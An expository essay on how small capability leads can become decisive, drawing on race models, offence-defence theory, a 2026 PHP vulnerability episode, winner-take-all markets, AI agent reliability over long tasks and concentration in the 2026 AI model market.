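Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a state gains little by cutting corners if a small lead hardly affects who wins. If the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead in capability divided by enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 chooses complete safety. One ahead by 0.45 chooses 50% safety, and one ahead by 0.09 chooses 10%, so nine races in ten end in disaster. Races can therefore be most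 dangerous when capabilities are balanced.

Whether revealing the rivals' capabilities makes the race safer also depends on decisiveness. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are close. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness makes the race safer when decisiveness (k) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At k = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

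In the first version of the model, only the winner's caution affects the risk. In a real race, the eventual loser may also run dangerous tests, which reduces the benefit each state gets from its own caution. If the two states affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither knows its own capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as in the first version, unless neither was taking any risk there.

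The historical evidence is much less precise than the model. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the race. The American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American buildup as a response to a large gap under secrecy, and the American reaction to the Sputnik satellite as a response to a small gap that had become public. Both explanations are plausible. But nobody can measure k in these cases, and it is hard to know how large a gap each government believed in, so the cases illustrate the model without really testing it.

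A lead can make a rival more cautious or more reckless, depending on how much the rival fears the leader's victory. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state won't use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe similar work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

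## Separating attack from defence and counting the fronts

A state that fears a stronger neighbour only has to survive, which often takes much less strength than defeating that neighbour. The contest success functions in the earlier steps treat both sides alike, which hides this difference. If the leader with 110 units has a 58% chance of beating a rival with 100, the rival must have a 42% chance of beating the leader, and neither looks safe. In reality, both may be safe if an attack by either would probably fail, or both may be in danger if it would probably succeed.

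### The offence-defence balance

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as what an attacker must spend to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If overcoming $1 million of defences takes $3 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Any such ratio applies only to one goal, one kind of fighting and one set of opponents, so a country that is hard to invade may still be easy to blockade.

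The ratio form can include this advantage as a multiplier on the defender's capability:

p = A^m / (A^m + (d·D)^m)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success, A and D are the attacker's and defender's capabilities, and d is the number of attacking units that one defending unit can offset. The table uses m = 3.42, Hwang's estimate for combat power.

| Defender's multiplier (d) | Leader (110) attacks rival (100) | Rival (100) attacks leader (110) |
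|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 89% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% |

With a multiplier of 2, the leader would need 200 units for an even chance and about 380 for a 90% chance, so a 10% lead hardly matters. With a multiplier of 0.5, the lead also hardly matters, because either side would probably win by attacking. The lead matters most when attack and defence are about equally easy.

This d is raised to the power m, unlike the earlier constant, which multiplies a side's whole score. When m is 3.42, a d of 2 multiplies the defender's score by 10.7.

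Under an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, partly because troops are more exposed when advancing than behind cover. This figure is hard to confirm from records because of how battles are chosen, a problem that also affects estimates of m.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that a shift towards defence does not always make states better off. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arming and the wars that still occur are large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper.

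### Why the balance can change with scale

A fixed multiplier implies that if $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often wrong. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, but a wall along the whole border may stop the attack, so doubling the defender's spending can much more than double its effect. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian border, and cost was a significant reason. Germany exploited this gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence might well have done better.

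Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that as both sides invest more, the attacker will often benefit at first and the defender later. They call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

Their model of a ground invasion has a border with N identical points where the attacker might strike, and the defender can't tell which of them it will choose. No reinforcements arrive during the battle. At most M soldiers can usefully fight for one side at any point, because more would get in each other's way and make an easier target for artillery. Each defender eliminates B attackers, so the attacker has to outnumber the defender by more than B to 1 at a point to break through there.

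Under these assumptions, the defender does best to spread its D soldiers evenly, and the attacker does best to send M soldiers to as many points as it can. At each of those points, the number who get through is

M − B × D/N

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses ten points, a B of 2 and an M of 1,000.

| Soldiers on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Total attackers who get through |
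|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 50 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

While the armies are small, extra soldiers mainly help the attacker get more through thinly held points. As the armies grow, the defender fills the border, and at 5,000 soldiers a side no attackers get through. An attacker with 5,500 would do no better, because only 1,000 can fight at any one point.

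That result depends heavily on the lack of reinforcements. If the attacker could send one wave after another to the same point while the defender couldn't replace its losses there, the first 1,000 attackers would eliminate the 500 defenders and the other 4,000 would get through unopposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that reasonable changes to their assumptions, including reinforcements, leave the basic mechanism intact, but they had not studied multi-round contests in depth.

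The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both halves of the pattern. The Allies used disinformation to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, and so outnumbered them on the beaches where they landed, but one of those beaches became congested. If both sides had had far more troops, the Germans could have guarded every plausible site properly, and if both had had far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough people to achieve anything.

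### Software flaws

A *zero-day* is a flaw in software that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for zero-days starts with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. It assumes that the two sides search independently, that the number of flaws each finds is proportional to its effort, and that no new flaws appear in the meantime. A flaw that the defender finds is no longer of any use to the attacker. On average, the attacker is left with

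A × (1 − D/N)

If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker has nine that the defender missed, so the defender's work has removed only one of the attacker's ten. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 that the defender missed. If each finds 90, the attacker again has nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

The average can make the defender look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one flaw to break in. Even if both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing the one the defender missed. If one flaw is enough, the defender isn't safe until it has found practically all of them.

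Shared tools could help the defender much sooner. If both sides use similar AI systems and find mostly the same flaws, the attacker will know of few that the defender doesn't. New flaws help the attacker, because even a defender that finds flaws quickly falls behind if its programmers add them faster.

### When growth favours the attacker throughout

Offensive-then-defensive scaling occurs when the defender can fully protect any given point and could eventually protect them all, but until then leaves gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must also achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

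Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence at sea is probably an exception, because a ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors without their interfering with one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target, and the ship fires two at every incoming missile. Then 9% of the missiles get through on average, so if both sides launch ten times as many, the ship takes ten times as many hits. Drones might be able to form such a wall, since they can hover, coordinate and intercept several attackers in turn, but nobody knows yet whether this would work.

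In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) add that the effects of larger numbers are easier to predict than those of a new kind of weapon, because people learn to use new weapons partly by trial and error. They expect AI to have both kinds of effect.

### When each front is a separate prize

In a *Colonel Blotto* game, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a field wins it. Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in *The Colonel Blotto Game* (2006). If the fields are equally valuable and each commander wants to win as many as possible, the weaker side's expected share is

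(weaker side's resources / stronger side's resources) / 2

So a side with half the resources can expect a quarter of the fields. A side with 100 units against 110 can expect 45%.

The weaker side does this well by giving up some fields. Suppose it has 100 units against 200, and there are 100 fields. The stronger side sends each field a random amount between zero and four units, or two on average. The weaker side picks half the fields at random and sends them nothing. It sends each of the others a random amount in the same range, so it wins about half of those, or a quarter of the total. The stronger side can't exploit this because it doesn't know which fields the weaker side has given up.

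Roberson's formula applies when there are at least three fields and the weaker side has at least 2/n of the stronger side's resources, where n is the number of fields. If the weaker side has half the stronger side's resources, the formula therefore requires at least four fields. Below 2/n, the weaker side does worse than the formula predicts. At 1/n or less it wins nothing, because the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire force on every field at once.

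The weaker side can expect much less if the whole prize goes to whoever wins most of the battles. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies many simultaneous battles, each following the ratio form. Suppose m is 1 and effort costs the weaker side three times as much. If both sides fight, they spend the same amount, and the weaker side wins each battle a quarter of the time. When the prize is divided in proportion to victories, it can expect a quarter of the prize however many battles there are. When a majority decides, its chance of the prize is 16% with three battles and 3% with 11. With enough battles, its expected prize no longer covers the cost of fighting, so it prefers to withdraw.

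### When every front has to hold

Some defenders lose everything if they lose anywhere. Water that breaks through a dyke at one point floods the whole area behind it, and an intruder who breaks into one server may be able to reach the rest of the network. If a defender has 100 fronts and a 99% chance of holding each, independently of the others, its chance of holding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

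| Chance of holding each front | All of 10 hold | All of 100 hold | All of 1,000 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A defender who goes from 10 fronts to 100 and wants to keep a 90% chance of holding them all must raise the chance of holding each one from 99% to 99.9%. In the ratio form with an m of 3.42, this takes about twice the strength at each front. With ten times as many fronts, the defender needs about 20 times as much strength in total.

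The 37% figure applies when the attacker tries every front with the same strength each time and the fronts fail independently. If the attacker can try only one front, the defender's chance of holding out is still 99%. If all the fronts would fail for the same reason, such as a faulty design, the chance that they all hold could be close to 99%, but a failure would mean losing all 100 at once.

An attacker who can strike only once may still benefit from having several fronts to choose from, because the defender has to divide its force. Suppose the leader has 110 units, the rival has 100, and the defender's multiplier is 2. If the rival knows where the attack is coming, the leader succeeds 11% of the time. If the rival has to keep 25 units on each of four fronts and can't move them, the leader can send everything to one front and succeeds 94% of the time. A defender who has to split its force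 equally needs a multiplier as large as the number of fronts to cancel out the split.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, provide a recent test of these ideas. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, were in code more than a decade old and allow an attacker to run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found them before attackers did. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz as saying that AI let one researcher do in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months.

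Details of the flaws leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws dated from 17 October. Millions more followed, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers that he had made easy to attack, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation.

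Some smaller attacks did succeed. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote on 29 October that one security firm had seen at least six. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign in which an attacker identified about 19,000 firewalls, chose 240 as targets and broke into 24. The attacker then focused on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream also found signs that the attacker had used AI tools.

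The case shows that defenders with good AI tools can find old and serious flaws and prepare fixes before mass attacks begin. But the fixes can't be the main reason so few early attacks succeeded, because on 22 October about 41 million exposed services still ran affected versions and only about 1 million ran fixed ones (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Many attacks failed because of an older protection that randomises where a program keeps its data in memory. At least two security firms had already developed ways around it, so it wasn't a permanent barrier.

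Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but here the defender also had to get the fix installed on millions of machines. How long that takes relative to an attack is part of the dynamics of a lead. Dream's account also shows why a low success rate may be enough for an attacker. One who will accept any of 240 targets can fail at 90% of them and still break into 24.

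The case cannot show that defenders with equal tools usually win. It isn't clear that the two sides' tools were equal here, and a single case is weak evidence of how often defenders find flaws first. We also hear about the flaws that defenders announce but not those that attackers keep secret, and some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't settle that, because precautions, some as drastic as Japanese banks going offline, may have helped to prevent one.

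### Distance, refuges and retaliation

Distance may let a weaker actor survive even where attack is easier than defence at close range, because much of the attacker's strength never arrives. An army far from home has to feed itself, guard its supply lines and leave soldiers behind to hold what it has taken. Kenneth Boulding called this loss of strength over distance the *loss-of-strength gradient* in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) treats geography as part of the offence-defence balance, along with technology and human factors.

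Suppose an army loses 5% of its remaining strength for every 100 kilometres it travels, and the defender fights at home at full strength. An attacker with 110 units can then match a rival with 100 only within about 190 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres it arrives with 66 units. An attacker with 200 units could match the same rival at about 1,350 kilometres. A 10% lead therefore threatens only close neighbours, and an actor needs a much larger lead to threaten a whole region.

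How steep the gradient is depends on the kind of attack. Railways and aircraft made it less steep, and for software attacks it is almost flat. Decoy servers recorded attempts on the PHP flaws from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries.

A *refuge* is a place where a beaten side can survive because the victor can't find it or doesn't think it worth searching for. Mountains, forests and friendly neighbouring countries have all served as refuges. Having many refuges helps the defender, because the attacker has to succeed at every one to eliminate its opponent. If an insurgent group has 20 hiding places and the army has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all is only about 12%.

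Retaliation protects a weak state by making an attack do the attacker more harm than victory is worth, even though it doesn't improve the state's chance of winning. Suppose a state has 40 hidden nuclear missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy each of them with a probability of 95%. On average two would survive, and the chance that none would is 13%. If conquering the state is worth 100 to the attacker and each surviving missile would do it 200 worth of damage, the attacker should expect to lose 400 to gain 100. The attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of destroying each missile were above 98.75%.

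This protection is strong, but it mainly deters large attacks. A state can credibly threaten to retaliate against an invasion, but probably not against the loss of one small island, so a leading state may still gain ground in steps too small to provoke a response. The calculation also assumes that each missile's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. If the attacker finds a way to track all the missiles at once, or to disable the system that gives the order to fire, a state that seemed secure can suddenly lose its protection.

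### Questions for classifying a real contest

1. What would each side count as success? Taking territory, destroying an opponent and surviving are different goals. Estimate each side's chance of success when it attacks, and don't assume that the two chances add up to 100%.
2. How large is the defender's multiplier, and at what scale did someone measure it? A figure from a thinly held border may not apply to a crowded one.
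3. How many points does the defender have to protect, and can it move its forces once it knows where the attack is?
4. How do the separate results combine? If each front is a prize of its own, a weak side can expect a share. If a majority decides, it may do better to withdraw. If one breach loses everything, even a much stronger defender may fail.
5. How many points can the attacker try, and would they fail independently? Cheap, repeated attempts favour the attacker.
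6. Could the defender ever cover every point? If so, growth on both sides may eventually help it. If not, growth may help the attacker indefinitely.
7. How much of the attacker's strength would reach the target, and what could the loser still do afterwards? An actor that can't win a battle may still be too distant, too well hidden or too dangerous to attack.

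## Judging whether a market rewards the best out of proportion

Most actors have to pay for their capability with money they earn in markets. If the leader with 110 units sells a product 10% better than those of its 99 rivals, it might earn 10% more than each of them, or it might take nearly all the revenue. Economists call a market winner-take-all when a slightly better product or performer earns most of the revenue. At least three mechanisms can concentrate revenue this way, and one of them doesn't require the winner to be better.

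### When the best can serve everyone

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the incomes of superstars by two conditions, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* restates. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. Second, one performer can serve a huge audience at little extra cost, for example by selling recordings.

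Suppose a million people would each pay up to $10.00 for an ordinary singer's recording and up to $10.10 for the best singer's, and copies cost nothing to make. Competition among the ordinary singers drives their price down to almost zero, so the best singer can charge just under 10 cents and sell to everyone. With a lead of 1%, she makes every sale, but she earns only about $100,000 because listeners could have an ordinary singer's recording, which is nearly as good, for almost nothing. If the audience grows to ten million, she earns ten times as much without singing any better. If each singer could perform for only 1,000 people, the same lead would earn her just $100 more than an ordinary singer.

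Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that winner-take-all markets had spread from sport and entertainment to law, medicine and many other professions. They also thought these markets attract too many contestants, because people deciding whether to enter consider their own chance of winning but not how much they reduce everyone else's.

Software meets Rosen's second condition especially well. Korinek and Ng (2017) describe digital innovations that have a fixed cost but cost nothing to reproduce, so they have increasing returns to scale. An innovator who can also keep others from using the innovation gains market power. In the singer example, market power would let the best singer charge much more than 10 cents.

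### When every step has to succeed

A small lead in quality can also grow within the production process. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a chain of n tasks. If we leave out capital, expected output is

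n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when everything goes right, and each q is the share of the product's value that one worker can be expected to preserve. In the simplest case, q is the chance of doing the task without a ruinous mistake, and the arithmetic is the same as for a defender who has to hold every front.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
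| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A firm whose workers succeed 99% of the time is about 4% better at each step than one whose workers succeed 95% of the time. It produces 1.5 times as many good products when ten steps must all succeed, and 62 times as many when 100 must.

In Kremer's model, a firm can't make up for poor workers by adding more of them to the same chain. The best workers also end up working together, because a mistake wastes more when everyone else has done well. Suppose two teams of ten each make one product, and ten of the workers do their task correctly 99% of the time while the other ten do so 95% of the time. Separating the workers by skill gives an expected 1.50 good products, while mixing them equally gives 1.47. A leading firm can therefore outbid its rivals for skilled staff, even if those staff would do the same work elsewhere.

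A small edge in reliability matters less when firms catch mistakes early. Suppose a product takes 100 steps. A firm that discovers defects only at the end needs about 169 attempts per good product if each step is 95% reliable, and fewer than three if each is 99% reliable. If it can check each step and repeat the failed ones, it needs about 105 steps at 95% and 101 at 99%, so most of the advantage disappears. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers discard defective items before wasting more effort on them. The best workers then take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands.

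### How long a task an AI agent can finish

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own, such as searching files and running programs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the chain arithmetic to agents. If every step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects one, then the longest task it can finish with probability s has

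H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. An agent with 99% reliability finishes a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% the figure is about 690. A user who needs the whole task to succeed 99% of the time can rely on the first agent for one step and the second for ten.

As with chess ratings, how steep these returns look depends on the unit. When an agent's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its average number of steps per error rises from 100 to 1,000, and the length of task it can complete grows in proportion. Measured this way, the improvement is already large before the steps are chained together. It removes nine errors in ten, which may be very hard to do.

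Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out long tasks that require no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the attempts to include a mistake.

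They then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors it contained, the more errors the models made afterwards, and larger models had the same problem. But models trained to reason at length before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5 would be right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.81%. The models are from 2025 and the task is artificial, but the results show that a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step can produce an 18-fold difference in length.

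### Whether the errors are independent

The formula can be badly wrong if errors come in clusters, as it is for fronts that all fail for the same reason. An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time if its errors are independent, but 95% of the time if it gets either every step right or every step wrong on each attempt.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 subtasks. If errors were independent, the single-subtask results would imply a 41% success rate on the 20-step chains, but the models succeeded 74% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked the final result and certain earlier steps but not every step. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that can handle the early parts of a workflow can usually handle the later ones.

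They also found that the models differed much more in consistency than in what they could do at their best. With five attempts at each task, the best and worst models were seven points apart in the share of tasks they solved at least once, but 44 points apart in the share they solved every time. A weaker model may do almost as well for a customer who can check the answers and try again, but a customer who must get a payment right the first time has reason to pay for a better one.

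*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents never recovered in 69.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. If each mistake had that chance of being fatal, an agent that gets 99% of steps right could finish about 99 steps half the time, compared with 69 if every mistake were fatal.

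Agents often have the information they need to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Better checking could therefore shrink the advantage of the most reliable model. The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

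Researchers have also used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study how AI agents' success rates fall as the time a human would need for the task increases. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted the data well. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on.

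*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% risk in each minute of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, the average risk is 5.5% at first. After 30 minutes, 74% of the easy runs are still going but only 4% of the hard ones, so the average risk among the remaining runs has fallen to 1.5%, although the risk within each task never changed.

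Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these effects. If the risk is constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. Zhao found no model whose data showed a falling risk. For five leading models, the results pointed to a rising risk in the older of two data releases, but in the newer one they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The risk could also appear to rise if tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

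The figures of 69 and 690 steps are therefore best used as a baseline. Anyone estimating how much a more reliable agent is worth for a particular job should test it on whole jobs of that length, with the checks and retries the real work would allow.

### When each customer makes the next more likely

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets in which a product improves, or becomes more useful, as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else drives on it too, even if the other side would have been just as good or better.

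In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology's value to a customer is

starting value + r × number of earlier adopters

Suppose customers choose between technologies A and B. Each customer initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose (r = 0.1). At first, everyone chooses the one they prefer. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even customers who naturally prefer B choose A, so A gets every new customer. One of the two technologies reaches this point after about 440 adoptions on average. A technology that is ten adopters ahead has a 74% chance of winning, even though neither is better overall.

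If r is negative, each adoption makes the technology more expensive or less useful, and the market stays divided. Once one technology gets too far ahead, even customers who would otherwise prefer it choose the other. If r is zero, customers follow their preferences, and the shares approach half each.

The winner can also be worse in the long run. If A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with every adopter, while B is worth 8 and gains 0.2, customers who go only by current value will all choose A. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 18. Lock-in can become more likely when customers try to predict each other's choices, according to the abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

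In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts his explanation of stardom with Rosen's. He argues that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others who know it too, so an artist may become a star without being more talented than the rest.

One can often tell these mechanisms apart by what happens when a slightly better rival arrives. If the market rewards the best because one seller can serve everyone, the rival should quickly take over. If the market has locked in to one product, a slightly better rival will fail, and even a much better one may fail. If the market rewards the best because reliability matters, the rival should do best in long and delicate jobs and have little advantage in short ones.

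### Reward, market share and capability

Someone who earns six times as much as someone else may be only slightly more capable. In Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier's 2008 model of chief executives' pay, replacing the executive ranked number 250 in talent with the best one would raise the value of number 250's firm by only 0.016%, yet the best executive earns more than six times as much.

In the model, the size of the firms explains this. An improvement of 0.016% is worth $8 million to a firm valued at $50 billion and $80 million to one valued at $500 billion. The largest firms can therefore outbid the others for a slightly better executive.

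Gabaix and Landier did not measure talent directly but inferred the 0.016% from pay and firm size, assuming that firms compete for talent and pay what it is worth. If executives largely set their own pay, the estimate of talent could be wrong even if the model predicts pay well. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, a later test by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that pay followed firm value during and after the financial crisis. From 2007 to 2009 firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28%, and from 2009 to 2011 firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. This supports the link between pay and firm size but doesn't test the estimate of talent.

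Market shares can mislead in the same way. Suppose two products have quality scores of 101 and 100, and customers choose between them according to the ratio form with m = 200, which makes them very sensitive to small differences in quality. The better product gets 88% of the market. Someone who sees only that share can't tell whether the product is 1% better and customers are very attentive, or it is twice as good and customers are much less attentive.

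A large market share also doesn't give a firm the power to coerce. A firm with 88% of the customers can raise its prices, but it can't force anyone to buy, and customers with an alternative can leave. To threaten the other 99 actors, it would have to turn its income into some other capability or control something they can't do without.

### What keeps one seller from taking everything

Differences in taste can keep several sellers in business. In the example of Arthur's model, people give up their preferred technology only when the other's lead is worth more than 2 points to them. If the benefit of having many adopters levels off at 1.5 points, everyone chooses the technology they prefer, and both survive.

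Limits on capacity have a similar effect. The best surgeon can operate on only a few hundred people a year, and everyone else has to go to another surgeon. AI models fall between surgeons and recordings, because a company can copy a model for almost nothing but needs computing power for every answer the model gives.

Customers may also use several suppliers, so one supplier's gain isn't always another's loss. Imitation reduces the leader's advantage or lets rivals offer nearly the same thing for less. Governments can break up a dominant firm, limit its prices or restrict its products. These forces can keep the leader from taking the whole market without closing the gap in quality.

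### AI models and chips in 2026

The market for AI models looks very concentrated by some measures and quite competitive by others. In the table, the session counts come from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions Across Six AI Chatbots* (2026), and the figures for visits that AI sends to websites come from Loupia's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (2026). 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) reports the share of firms that pay each company, and Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports which platform firms mainly use to build agents.

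| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on six chatbots, September | 81% | – | – |
| Visits from AI assistants to websites, August | 95% | under 3% | – |
| US firms paying for its AI, July | 39.7% | 6.2% | 43.5% |
| Main agent platform of 162 firms, August | 33% | 24% | 11% |

The third row covers more than 70,000 customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. These customers are smaller than the average firm, and the figures may miss those that get Google's AI as part of its office software. A firm can pay more than one AI company, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100.

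Even among consumers, the result depends on the measure. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but Gemini accounts for hardly any of the visits in Loupia's data. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority by another measure.

OpenAI is far ahead with consumers but not with firms. A likely reason is that consumers keep using the assistant they know, while firms compare the alternatives. According to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), firms readily change models because of performance, price or restrictions on data. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers only in May, by 41% to 39%. Cheap copying alone can't explain the difference between the two markets, because OpenAI can copy its models equally cheaply for both.

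Switching may be harder once a firm has built its own software around a supplier. Of the 75 firms in Marshall's data that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69% made it their main one, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. These samples are small, and the survey doesn't show whether the firms stayed because switching would be expensive or because they liked the product.

Prices suggest that competition is strong. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) wrote in October that cheaper models were pushing business spending down and would threaten the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a news report, says both companies had cut some prices by about half, and that spending stayed almost flat while use kept rising. If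 so, customers got much of the benefit of better models, as listeners do when the best singer can charge only 10 cents.

The most advanced model didn't automatically earn the most either. 凤凰网 reports that in July, Ramp's customers spent about a quarter less on Anthropic's Fable 5 than on OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. A government order had taken Fable 5 off the market until 1 July, which affected the comparison.

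Nvidia's position in AI chips owes something to Arthur's mechanism as well as to the quality of its chips. Programmers have written a great deal of software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes its chips more useful to the next buyer. But its largest customers have the money and motive to design their own chips, and Google and Amazon have done so. Making chips also takes factories and materials, so when the leading supplier can't meet demand, buyers turn to others. A chipmaker that others can't replace has more power over them than a chatbot with many users does, because it can decide who gets the scarce chips.

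### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin was designed to prevent concentration. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record and collect a reward. Each miner's chance of winning is its share of the total computing power, which is the ratio form with m = 1. A miner with 10% more power than another wins 10% more often, so the contest itself does not reward larger miners out of proportion to their power.

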